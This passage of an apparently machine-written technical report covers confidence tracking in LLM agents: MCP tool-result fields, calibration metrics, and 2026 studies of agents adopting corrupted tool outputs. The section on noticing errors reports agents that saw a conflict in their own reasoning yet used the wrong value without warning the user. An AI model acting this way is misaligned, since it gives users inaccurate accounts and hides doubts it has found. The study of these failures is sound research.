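# Tracking Confidence and Reliability in Tool Outputs and Streamed Model Tokens

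## Tool returns, token streams and what confidence means

Confidence tracking in AI agents is the attempt to estimate how likely each piece of information an agent receives or produces is to be right, and to keep that estimate attached as the information moves from step to step. An *agent* here is a language model that runs in a loop: it can call tools such as a web search, a database or a calculator, read the results, and act again. The usual interfaces have no place for such an estimate. A tool's answer reaches the model as plain text, and the model's answer reaches the user the same way, so a stale price looks exactly like a fresh one. Engineers and researchers have proposed several remedies, including records of where a claim came from, trust levels on tools and values, confidence estimates for the words a model produces, and rules for combining confidence over a long run. These remedies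 address unintentional error and ignorance. Deliberate attacks through tool outputs belong to a related literature on security, where some of these methods started.

### The agent loop

In a small example pipeline, a customer asks an agent what a product costs in the customer's own currency. The agent searches the web for the price, reads the result, converts the amount with a calculator and streams the answer back.

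The model runs neither the search nor the calculator. It writes a short structured request with the name of a tool and the arguments for it. Ordinary program code around the model reads the request, makes the call, and adds the outcome to the text that the model gets next. That outcome is the *tool return*. The model then continues from the longer text, with another request or with an answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, write such a run as a *trajectory*:

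$$\tau = (s_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T)$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, each $a_t$ is an action and each $o_t$ is what the action returned. In the pipeline, $s_0$ holds the customer's question, $a_1$ is the search, $o_1$ is the text of a product page, $a_2$ is the call to the calculator, $o_2$ is the converted amount, and $a_3$ is the answer.

The calculator is the reliable part, but it makes errors from the search harder to detect. If the search returned last year's price, the calculator correctly multiplies that price by the exchange rate, and nothing in the result $o_2$ shows that $o_1$ was doubtful.

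### What the model receives after a call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common open standard for connecting tools to agents. A *server* offers the tools, and a *client* inside the application that runs the agent calls them. *The New MCP Roadmap*, by two lead maintainers (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), puts downloads of the main software kits at close to half a billion a month. The current revision of the specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the project's blog post *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next one.

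Under the specification's chapter on tool calls, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the search in the pipeline would return something like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "(text of the product page, with a price in it)" }
  ],
  "isError": false
}
```

A result can have five fields in all. The definitions in GenMCP, a software library that follows the MCP schema, list them together.

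| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `resultType` | Whether the result is final or the server needs more input first |
| `content` | Text, images, audio or links |
| `structuredContent` | Data as a JSON value, a format that programs can parse |
| `isError` | Whether the tool reported a failure |
| `_meta` | Free space for additional metadata |

No field indicates how reliable a tool return is, though a few appear to. The `isError` flag covers failures that the server detected, such as a date in the wrong format or another service that did not respond. A call to a tool that does not exist produces a separate protocol error. If a search returns a product page with an outdated price, the search itself worked, so the flag stays at `false` and there is no protocol error. Such a return is a *silent error*, a wrong tool return that arrives in the expected format with no error message.

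A tool can also declare an output schema, which describes the form its structured data must take. The server must then conform to the schema, and the client should check that it did. A price tool's schema might require a number and a currency code. Checking the output against this schema would catch a missing currency but not a wrong price, because a wrong price is also a number.

Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) defines an optional `priority` annotation for content, a number from 0 to 1 that can be misread as confidence. It measures importance, with 1 meaning effectively required and 0 entirely optional, so a document with a priority of 1 can still be wrong. The `lastModified` timestamp, also optional, is more useful for judging reliability, since an old date on a price is a reason to doubt the price. But a page that a shop edited yesterday can still show last year's price.

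Servers can also attach hints to a tool's definition. Three of the four behavioural hints concern side effects: whether a call changes anything, whether the change is destructive, and whether a repeat call is safe. The fourth, `openWorldHint`, marks tools that deal with outside entities, such as web search. In a March 2026 blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) suggest that a client could treat this hint as a reason to scrutinise the output. This is about the closest the standard comes to indicating reliability, but the hint is a yes-or-no property of the tool, so it can't distinguish good returns from bad ones.

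A server's developer could put a confidence figure into `_meta` today, but client software ignores keys it does not recognise, as the maintainers note about the same field on tool definitions. Even `structuredContent`, which the standard defines, often fails to reach the model. The *MCP tool results · field-visibility survey* traces what 19 open-source client implementations forward, based on their source code. Ten forward only `content`, so they would drop a confidence value in the structured data. Four forward the structured data and drop the text. Four forward both, and one forwards both when both are present and otherwise uses whichever exists. To get a reliability value to the model in all nineteen, a server would have to write it twice, once as data and once as a sentence in the text.

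### Proposals of 2026

The March post lists five open proposals for new annotations. The one closest to this report's subject covers trust and sensitivity and comes from staff at GitHub and OpenAI. It uses "trust" in the security sense. Several of the proposals would add metadata that lets a client detect when a session combines private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside. In such a session, someone who plants instructions in the content could extract the data. Trust in this sense doesn't cover accuracy, since an honest shop's outdated page poses no such threat but is still wrong. The interest group that reviews these proposals adopted its charter in April. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists the trust proposal as a draft, and its open questions include whether tool *responses* should carry annotations at all.

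When the first hints were under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, asked what a client could do with a flag it cannot trust. His objection concerned hints about a tool's behaviour, but it applies at least as strongly to reports of accuracy. If the server in the pipeline attached a confidence to its price, it would still report high confidence when its copy of the page was out of date and nothing on the server detected this. Self-reported reliability helps with errors a tool can detect in itself, but not with silent errors.

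Outside MCP, *MARC* (c4tz, 2026) proposes a common format for disclosing uncertainty. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the body that develops internet standards, and expires on 4 November 2026. A MARC record gives a confidence band (low, medium or high), what the band applies to, and the main source of uncertainty. The record describes a decision the agent has to make, such as whether to answer or search again, and the draft does not cover the format of tools. Each deployment sets its own thresholds for the bands, so the draft warns receivers not to assume that "high" from one system means the same as "high" from another.

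### Tokens and streaming

The other half of the problem lies in the model's own output. A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of one. From the text so far the model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v/\theta}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\theta}}$$

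The setting $\theta$ is the *temperature*; a low value concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. The software picks one token from this distribution and appends it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution for the next position.

*Streaming* means sending tokens as they are generated, before the response is complete. The stream normally contains only the chosen tokens, not their probabilities or the rejected candidates. A digit of the price that had probability 0.99 therefore looks the same as one that had 0.40 when another candidate had 0.35. The early tokens also reach the customer before the later ones are generated, so nobody can have checked the whole answer by then.

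Some interfaces release token probabilities on request. These are somewhat useful for detecting errors, but they are not probabilities that a claim is true. Lin and colleagues point out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to opening with "Paris", 0.3 to "It's" and 0.2 to the first word of a full sentence with the same content. The most likely first token then has a probability of 0.5, although every continuation ends at the same correct answer. Token probabilities can also be high when a claim is wrong. An agent that copies a price from a tool return may well give each digit a probability near 1, because the digits are in the text. Those probabilities reflect how predictable the digits are when copying, so they would be just as high if the tool had returned last year's price.

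These gaps led to the complaint that started this line of work. AXON is an early-stage programming language for directing language models. AXON's developers object that existing agent frameworks treat tool results as "trusted strings", so that a web search gets the same trust as a database query. They also write that, in streaming, "partial tokens arrive without any notion of confidence, reliability, or epistemic state". This is a roughly accurate description of the interfaces, and MCP supports it for tools. But "trusted" also implies that models accept what tools return, and a missing label does not force them to. A model might well notice that a price returned by a tool is absurd. How often models notice such errors is an empirical question.

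### Confidence and calibration

*Confidence* is a number from 0 to 1 offered as the probability that a claim, a step or a whole run is correct. The usual minimum demand on such a number is *calibration*: of the claims with confidence 0.8, 80% should be right. Write $c$ for the confidence, and let $Y$ be 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is not. Calibration then requires, for every value $p$ that the confidence takes,

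$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p.$$

Suppose an agent answers ten price questions and gets five right. A *sorting* estimator gives a confidence of 0.8 to five answers, four of them right, and 0.2 to the other five, one of them right. A *constant* estimator gives 0.5 to all ten. An *inflated* estimator finds the same two groups as the sorting one but gives them 0.99 and 0.7.

The most common measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One divides the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

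$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

This comes to $0.5 \times |0.8 - 0.99| + 0.5 \times |0.2 - 0.7| = 0.345$ for the inflated estimator and zero for the sorting and constant estimators.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - Y_i)^2$$

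The Brier score also rewards honest reporting. If a claim is true with probability $q$ and the estimator reports $c$, the expected score is $q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2$. The derivative with respect to $c$ is $2(c-q)$, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, only at $c = q$.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends on the ranking of the confidence values, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

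| Estimator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting (0.8 and 0.2) | 0 | 0.160 | 0.80 |
| Constant (0.5) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Inflated (0.99 and 0.7) | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.80 |

The constant estimator, which assigns every answer the agent's overall success rate, is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't help anyone decide which prices to double-check first. Anyone who knows that rate can build the estimator without looking at the answers, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a confidence signal works.

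The Brier score does differ between the two calibrated estimators. Lin and colleagues cite Murphy's 1973 decomposition, in which the score equals a miscalibration term, minus a *resolution* term for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. This gives $0 - 0.09 + 0.25$ for the sorting estimator, $0 - 0 + 0.25$ for the constant one, and about $0.143 - 0.09 + 0.25$ for the inflated one. The inflated estimator has the worst score but is easier to repair than the constant one. With enough past answers whose outcomes are known, one can map 0.99 to 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.2 and recover the sorting estimator. The constant estimator can't be repaired this way because it gives easy and hard cases the same confidence.

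Ten answers are far too few to measure ECE reliably. Even if the sorting estimator's numbers were exactly right in the long run, a fresh batch with five answers in each group would have exactly four right in the 0.8 group and one right in the 0.2 group only about one time in six. Otherwise, the measured ECE would be above zero by chance. Lin and colleagues add that the choice of bins can change which method scores best. They say agents pose a more basic difficulty, because most of these measures require knowing whether each prediction was correct, and that information is often missing for the middle steps of a run. AUROC can also mislead if long runs fail more often, since a signal that only tracks length will then seem to predict failure.

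### Where the uncertainty comes from

A single number also leaves out the reason for the doubt. Suppose the agent in the pipeline has a confidence of 0.5 in its price. The customer's question may have been ambiguous because the product comes in two sizes. The model may not know the product because it came out after training ended. Or the search tool may be unreliable and have returned an old page. Asking the customer resolves the ambiguity but doesn't correct the old page, and looking the product up supplies missing knowledge but doesn't show which size the customer meant. The MARC draft by c4tz includes the rule that low confidence alone is not enough to determine the right action.

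Statisticians have a formal version of part of this distinction. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is noise or ambiguity in the task itself, and *epistemic* uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. Let $\theta$ now stand for a model's parameters, with a probability distribution over the values that fit the training data. Write $H$ for entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, and $I$ for mutual information, here the extent to which the answer $y$ to a question $x$ depends on which parameters one picks. Then

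$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\bigr] + I(y;\theta \mid x).$$

The left side is the total uncertainty, and the terms on the right are the aleatoric and epistemic parts. Suppose two versions of a model are equally plausible and a question has two possible answers. If each version splits its probability evenly between the answers, the total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If each version is certain of a different answer, the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic because it comes from disagreement between the versions. The averaged prediction is fifty-fifty in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

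Lin and colleagues note that a deployed language model is a single version. Applying the formula naively to one version gives zero disagreement and counts all missing knowledge as noise. Researchers therefore use substitutes for multiple versions, such as small ensembles of modified models.

The unreliable tool fits neither category well. Its errors originate outside the model, so examining the model cannot reveal that a shop's page is out of date. The error is noise from the agent's position, but the agent can sometimes reduce it by acting. Lin and colleagues list repeated queries and checks against other sources among the responses. Repeating a query helps when a service fails at random. But if the search tool keeps serving the same old copy of the page, five queries will return the same wrong price, and their agreement is no evidence that the price is right.

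Lin and colleagues list two further sources in agents. Errors from early steps accumulate along the trajectory, and one agent takes over claims from another, often without information about how uncertain those claims originally were.

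## What agents do when a tool returns a wrong answer

A silent error is a wrong result in the expected format, so an agent can catch it only by checking the content. In 2026, several research groups tested how well agents catch these errors, mostly by altering tool outputs and comparing the agents' answers with the correct ones. The agents often used the wrong values in their final answers, even when the model could produce the right answer without the tool, and they rarely warned the user.

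### Silent errors in ordinary tools

Most of these experiments plant the errors, so they don't show whether working tools make them. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for naturally occurring errors in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. A language model searched documentation, release notes and bug reports for places where information might get lost, and an agent then ran queries to test each suspected problem. The researchers checked 198 test cases on 15 biomedical databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures. They traced 52 to the API, the interface through which programs reach a database, and 25 to the wrapper, the code that adapts the API for an agent.

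Most of these failures were omissions. AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows predicted activity on its website, but its API leaves those fields out. In another case the API capped the number of records, and the agent presented the capped list as complete. A few errors came from the agent itself. ChIP-Atlas, a genomics database, scores its results as $-10\log_{10} Q$, where $Q$ is a measure of statistical significance, so a $Q$ of 0.01 gives a score of 20. The agent read the score as a general measure of confidence. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent took a tool's verdict as proof of something the tool does not check.

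Singh and colleagues picked databases with documented candidate problems and wrote the tests around them, so the figure of 91 in 198 is not a failure rate. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) probed 15 public research APIs with mistakes an agent might plausibly make. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. The worst count was 691 times too large. Of the 14 APIs they could test with an oversized page request, six returned fewer records than requested without an error. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one silent fault.

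### How often agents adopt a wrong return

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with three kinds of tool and corrupted each kind's output in a different way.

The agents answered 418 factual questions using web search. A language model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer the researchers had chosen in advance. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible wrong answer was a former chancellor, Olaf Scholz. The other two wrong answers were "11", which was the answer to an unrelated question, and an invented name, Teslan Fengrave.

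The second tool was a *sub-agent*, another language model that summarises a document and reports back. The researchers either replaced a main claim in its summary with a false one or added a false claim to a correct summary. One false claim was that the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, used convolution instead of attention.

The agents solved 300 arithmetic problems with a code executor. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the program's output by a factor of up to 2 in the mild condition and about 2 to 101 in the severe one. They also reversed the sign for half the problems. In the price pipeline, a correct conversion of 119.00 might come back as 142.80 or −142.80.

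Write $E = 1$ if the corrupted content reached the agent and $A = 1$ if the final answer uses it. Write $K = 1$ if the model got the item right in at least two of three attempts without the tool. The two main measures are then

$$\text{adoption rate} = \Pr(A = 1 \mid E = 1), \qquad \text{override rate} = \Pr(A = 1 \mid E = 1, K = 1).$$

The override rate leaves out the items on which the agent had nothing better than the tool to go on. Averaged over the 14 models, the results were:

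| Tool | Corruption | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim replaces a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Mild numerical error | 35.5% | 33.5% |
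| Code executor | Severe numerical error | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Models differ widely from these averages. Muse Glimmer-30B and GPT-5.4-nano each solve about 93% of the arithmetic problems unaided. When the code output contained mild errors, Muse gave up its correct answer in 4.7% of cases and GPT-5.4-nano in 60.2%. Muse was far less resistant to errors in search, where it gave up its correct answer in 59.1% of cases, so a model that resists errors from one tool may not resist them from another.

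Agents adopt fewer wrong answers when the error is obvious, but still more than one might hope. In the mild condition with code, agents adopted 56.3% of the wrong numbers that kept the right sign and 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. A reversed sign is easy to detect in most of these problems, because the product of two positive numbers can't be negative.

Yang and colleagues also ran 90 of the search questions on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted plausible wrong answers in 48.9% to 59.3% of cases, with override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%. The samples are small (the 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%), and all four models now have successors. But Dip and colleagues still saw the problem in the later GPT-5.6 family, where three models reported a wrong count in 70.2% of runs when a catalogue silently returned wrong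 numbers.

Errors also combine when a task needs more than one tool. In another test, six models had to look up a literary fact and use it in a calculation. When both tools returned correct answers, the models solved 98.4% to 98.8% of the tasks, depending on whether the fact came from search or a sub-agent. When both returned wrong answers, accuracy fell to between 19.8% and 26.2%.

### Noticing an error and using it anyway

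An agent that adopts a doubtful value could at least warn the user. Yang and colleagues found warnings in 4.2% of final answers that used corrupted search or code results (1,085 of 25,659). Muse accounted for 727 of these warnings, and the rate excluding Muse is 1.5%.

Agents sometimes notice a problem with a tool's answer and use it anyway. The two Qwen models with a reasoning mode expose their full reasoning, so Yang and colleagues could read what came before each wrong answer. In code runs where the models adopted a mildly wrong number, the smaller model mentioned a conflict 87.9% of the time and the larger one 96.0%. They wrote down the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2% of these runs, respectively. The smaller model warned the user in none of its 355 runs, and the larger in 12 of 173.

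The conflict figures are somewhat too high because they also count remarks about formatting or rounding. The figures for the correct value are harder to dismiss. Other developers release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the lower rates for GPT models (4.1% and 13.8% for conflicts in code) may be due to omissions in the summaries.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, separately measured whether agents noticed a fault and what they did next. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system and a travel booking service. In each faulty trial, one tool call went wrong. Three of the four fault types gave an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. The fourth gave a wrong result with no error, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. A separate model read the tool's result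 and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% | 936 |
| Silent error | 58.8% | 374 |
| Correct result | 26.8% | 306 |

In the last row, agents reported problems in about a quarter of trials where the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% in the row above probably comes from agents that would have reported a problem anyway. The three explicit faults call for quite different responses, but agents detected them at rates within half a percentage point of one another. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of a result.

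This measure counts only what the agent wrote to the user or alongside its next call, so an agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it counts as a miss. The Qwen traces suggest that this happens a lot. It may also explain an odd result in Kraishan's data, where reasoning models were counted as noticing errors 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, reasoning reduced the adoption of plausible errors for both sizes of Qwen model and all three tools. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, likewise found that removing the agents' written reasoning made confident wrong answers 8.3 points more common. Reasoning therefore seems to help somewhat, even if the agent's visible messages don't show it.

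An agent can notice an error and still fail to correct it. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 167 identical situations by replaying recorded e-commerce workflows up to a chosen point and then giving the agent a correct value, a plausible wrong one or an explicit failure. Plausible wrong values cut task success to roughly half the level achieved with correct values, and explicit failures reduced it less. Some agents recognised a problem but did not fetch the value again. Others fetched the right value but did not use it in their answer.

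Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of the benchmark because an agent can't recognise one without some evidence of the date. Last year's price in the pipeline is this kind of error, so the published detection rates are weak evidence of how often agents would catch it. The rate for undated stale values is probably lower.

### The same number from a tool and from a user

Yang and colleagues also tested whether it matters how corrupted content reaches a model. They gave six models the same kinds of corrupted content as a tool return, as information from the user, or as background text under a "Context" heading.

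| Content | Tool return | From the user | Context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

For code, the adoption rate was more than 20 times higher when the number came from a tool. Search and the sub-agent showed no similar gap, which suggests that models don't give special authority to tools in general.

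The researchers caution that the conditions also differed in tool access and in how the interaction was structured. These differences may matter for code partly because the published instructions for the code executor include "Use the tool to solve the problem", while those for search only mention that the tool exists. An agent that reports the executor's number may partly be following that instruction. A model that gets a number from the user can do the sum itself, which these models usually get right. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but it does show that a test with wrong text in the prompt can badly underestimate how often an agent will accept the same error from a tool.

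### What a second check can find

The obvious response to a doubtful result is to check it. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduces ToxicBench, a benchmark that tests when checking works. The agents answer questions about small data tables. The tables stay correct, but a program between the tool and the agent changes some of the answers. In one task, the agent asks which store had the highest revenue. The answer it receives has the right amount, $450,000, but the wrong store's name. The amount looks reasonable because it is correct, so the agent would have to go back to the table's rows to find the error.

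A GPT model running in three agent frameworks solved 92% to 99% of 118 tasks when its tools returned correct results. Its success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when a program interfered with the results. A wrong result reached the agent in only 74% to 86% of the runs with interference, so the drop in affected runs was probably larger.

Tao and Yin then compared ways of checking, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and corrupting only the first relevant return. A single attempt succeeded in 89% of tasks. Starting over and keeping the second answer gave 100%. Asking a second run to verify the first answer gave 90%, or 97% with a checklist. The automatic scoring accounts for much of the difference between repetition and verification. On a subset of 20 tasks, human raters gave both repetition and simple verification 100%, while automatic scoring had put verification at 80%.

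Repetition worked here because the second run could get correct data. Another test, on 24 tasks with public tables, kept the starting point fixed and varied the data the second run received. With correct data, 48 of 48 repeats and 47 of 48 reviews reached the right answer. When every relevant value was still corrupted, neither method succeeded once in 48 attempts. In a larger set of 1,572 runs where the corruption could recur, there were 101 cases in which the agent made a relevant check and still gave the wrong answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check had returned corrupted data.

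The 118 tasks use tables of 3 to 12 rows that Tao and Yin made for the benchmark, so the percentages may not carry over to real data work. The dependence on independent evidence should still hold there, because checking an answer requires a separate source to compare it with.

### When it is reasonable to trust the tool

One objection is that tools are usually right, and that agents use them because the model's own answers are worse. Data from Yang and colleagues support the premise. The six models in their prompt experiments answered about 53% of the search questions correctly without the tool and 94.2% with correct search results. For arithmetic, the figures were about 86% and 99.8%.

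A simple calculation shows how far the objection goes. Suppose the tool is right with probability $r$, the model's own answer is right with probability $m$, and their errors are independent. If the two disagree and exactly one of them is right, the odds in favour of the tool are

$$\frac{r(1-m)}{m(1-r)}.$$

These odds exceed 1 exactly when $r > m$. If a model gets 90% of sums right and a calculator gets 99% right, the model should accept the calculator's answer when they disagree, because the odds are 11 to 1 that the calculator is right. On this view, it was often sensible for models in the experiments to adopt the tool's answer, even though the researchers had made sure it was wrong.

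The override rate is only a partial answer to the objection. It shows that the model could produce the correct answer, but the agent, unlike the researchers, doesn't know which items those are. An agent that gets 90% of sums right can't tell from that figure alone whether the current sum is among the other 10%. Some of the "known" answers may also be luck. In one extension, agents answering four-choice questions about long documents had an override rate of 91.9%, but they were right only 40.3% of the time without the sub-agent's report. Guessing among four options gets at least two of three attempts right about 16% of the time, so some of the answers that the report displaced were probably guesses.

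Even so, sensible deference doesn't fully explain these results. An agent that weighed $m$ against $r$ would hold on to its own answer more firmly for facts that never change, but the override rate in search was nearly the same for those facts (53.9%) as for fast-changing ones (56.1%). All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several switched to Albert II after reading corrupted search results. The content of a return is also evidence of whether it is correct. A result that gives "11" as the name of a chancellor is wrong, however reliable the search engine usually is. And an agent that defers to a tool still has no reason to keep quiet about a conflict it has found.

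Agents also make the opposite mistake of keeping their own wrong answer when a correct tool output contradicts their reasoning. In *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), this accounted for at least 15% of errors on mathematical problems in every combination of four models and four datasets. *ToolGate* (2026) reports that when a tool was wrong and the earlier answer of an agent working with images was right, the answer turned wrong in 13.9% of cases (43 of 309), a much lower rate than Yang and colleagues found. The size of the problem therefore varies a lot with the task. General distrust of tools is not a good remedy. If 5% of search returns were wrong and agents adopted 68% of those, 3.4% of answers would contain a tool's error, whereas the models in the prompt experiments would lose about 40 points of accuracy on these questions by giving up search altogether.

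### Prompts, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tried several ways to make agents more selective, starting with three added instructions. One was to *compare* the return with the model's existing knowledge, another was to *verify* conflicting returns with a different query or calculation, and the third was to *disclose* conflicts to the user. The table shows how often agents adopted plausible errors, with accuracy on correct returns in brackets, averaged over six models.

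| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Verify | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Disclose | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

Comparing reduced adoption most in search and with the sub-agent, but the models then also rejected good information. One Qwen model's accuracy with correct search results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Verifying caused almost no such drop, and the researchers recommend it as a starting point. The search test probably understates the value of verifying, because the setup also corrupted the follow-up searches, so the agent could not find an independent source. The wording of the instruction seems to matter. When Kraishan added a line asking two models to briefly check whether each result was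 what they expected, their detection of silent errors went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

In the experiment most relevant to confidence tracking, the researchers labeled each corrupted search result with a source or a reliability rating and told the models to consider the label.

| Label on the corrupted results | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Reliability "Low" | 70.3% |
| Reliability "High" | 74.9% |
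| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability 0.50 | 71.8% |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Source: Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X | 71.1% to 72.4% |

The "Low" label reduced adoption for all six models, and the reduction was 4.0 points on the questions that allow a direct comparison. Without the instruction to consider the labels, no label had a statistically significant effect on average.

A reliability of 0.10 presumably means that the result has a one in ten chance of being right. The agents still used results with that label 71.5% of the time, only 2.2 points less than when the label was 0.95. Better calibration wouldn't fix this, since the models hardly reacted to even this large a difference. Estimating a confidence and only showing it to the model should therefore bring an improvement of a few points at best, unless something else makes the model act on it.

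This test is limited because every result in a given condition carried the same label, so the agent could never choose a "High" result over a "Low" one. Labels that separate good results from bad ones in the same list could well have a larger effect. Another limitation is that the models had no special training in using such labels.

Training against the problem directly did not work well either. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on examples of good behaviour, on pairs of better and worse responses, or with rewards for correct answers. The pairs gave the most consistent results, but the largest gain was small. One Qwen model's adoption rate fell from 83.1% to 78.4%, while its accuracy with correct returns fell by 1.7 points. For GPT-OSS-20B, examples that included resistance to wrong returns raised adoption from 68.8% to 78.6%. The training runs used only 258 examples and 327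 pairs, so a developer might do better at full scale.

The last remedy acts on the model's internal activations, the values it computes while processing text. A simple classifier trained on these activations separated correct from corrupted code output almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 in three models, even though the models had accepted both. The activations therefore contain information about the error that the model does not use, although some of it may only reflect odd-looking numbers in the output.

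The researchers then tried *activation steering*, shifting the models' activations in the direction associated with corrupted returns. Weak steering lowered one Qwen model's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy on corrupted problems from 23% to 29%. Steering four times as strong lowered adoption to 3%, but it also lowered accuracy with *correct* returns from 100% to 10%. The two other models showed no comparable gain in accuracy.

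### Warnings and withheld values

Dip and colleagues tested more directly what happens when something other than the model decides how to handle a suspect result. They used counts from a catalogue of 400 records, and a correct API's counts must satisfy an identity. If 150 records come from humans, the number of human blood samples plus the number of human samples that are not blood must equal 150. An API that ignores the blood filter returns 150 for both queries, so the sum is 300. The harness, the program code that runs the agent's tool calls, can send these extra queries itself and prove that a count is wrong.

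Across seven open models, the researchers compared different uses of this proof:

| What the harness did with a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warned the model | 70.1% |
| Warned the model, whose prompt allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% |

With the warning, the models' stated confidence fell to 0.43, from 1.00 on fault-free runs, but most of them still reported the wrong number. Letting the models give no answer greatly reduced errors on average, though error rates ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When they had a similar permission but not the check's evidence, 73.3% of answers were wrong. When the harness withheld the count, no model's error rate exceeded 4%, and accuracy on fault-free tasks stayed at 84.9%.

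These results are consistent with the weak effect of labels in search. They also suggest that agents go wrong partly because they habitually give an answer, and a confidence value alone does not change that habit. The gain comes mostly from the agent giving no answer instead of a wrong one, and the agent rarely finds the right count. The method also requires a property that every correct return must satisfy, which exists for filtered counts but not for a price on a shop's page. Where no exact check exists, Dip and colleagues' system uses patterns learned from earlier responses, and it only warns the model because those patterns can be mistaken.

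## How tools change a model's stated confidence

The warnings in Dip and colleagues' tests lowered the models' *stated confidence*, the probability that a model reports when asked. An agent usually gets no such warning, so its stated confidence depends on how the model reacts to the tool and its result. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this reaction in a small model. On questions the model got wrong, search raised its stated confidence and code lowered it.

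### Evidence tools and verification tools

Xuan and colleagues divide tools by the feedback they give. An *evidence tool* brings in outside information that may be noisy or irrelevant. Web search is the main example, and others include document retrieval and API queries. A *verification tool*, such as a code interpreter or calculator, executes something and returns a deterministic result. In the price pipeline, the search is an evidence tool and the calculator is a verification tool.

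The boundary between verification and evidence is blurry. SQL database queries count as verification and API queries count as evidence, though both may fetch the same record. A "deterministic" tool always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can still be wrong.

The pilot study used one open model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three configurations:

- **No tool:** the model answers from what it learned in training.
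- **Prompted tool use:** the prompt lets the model call a tool, but its weights stay the same.
- **Trained tool use:** the model has also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to improve its use of the tool.

The search questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two sets of factual questions. For code, the model solved problems from MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students.

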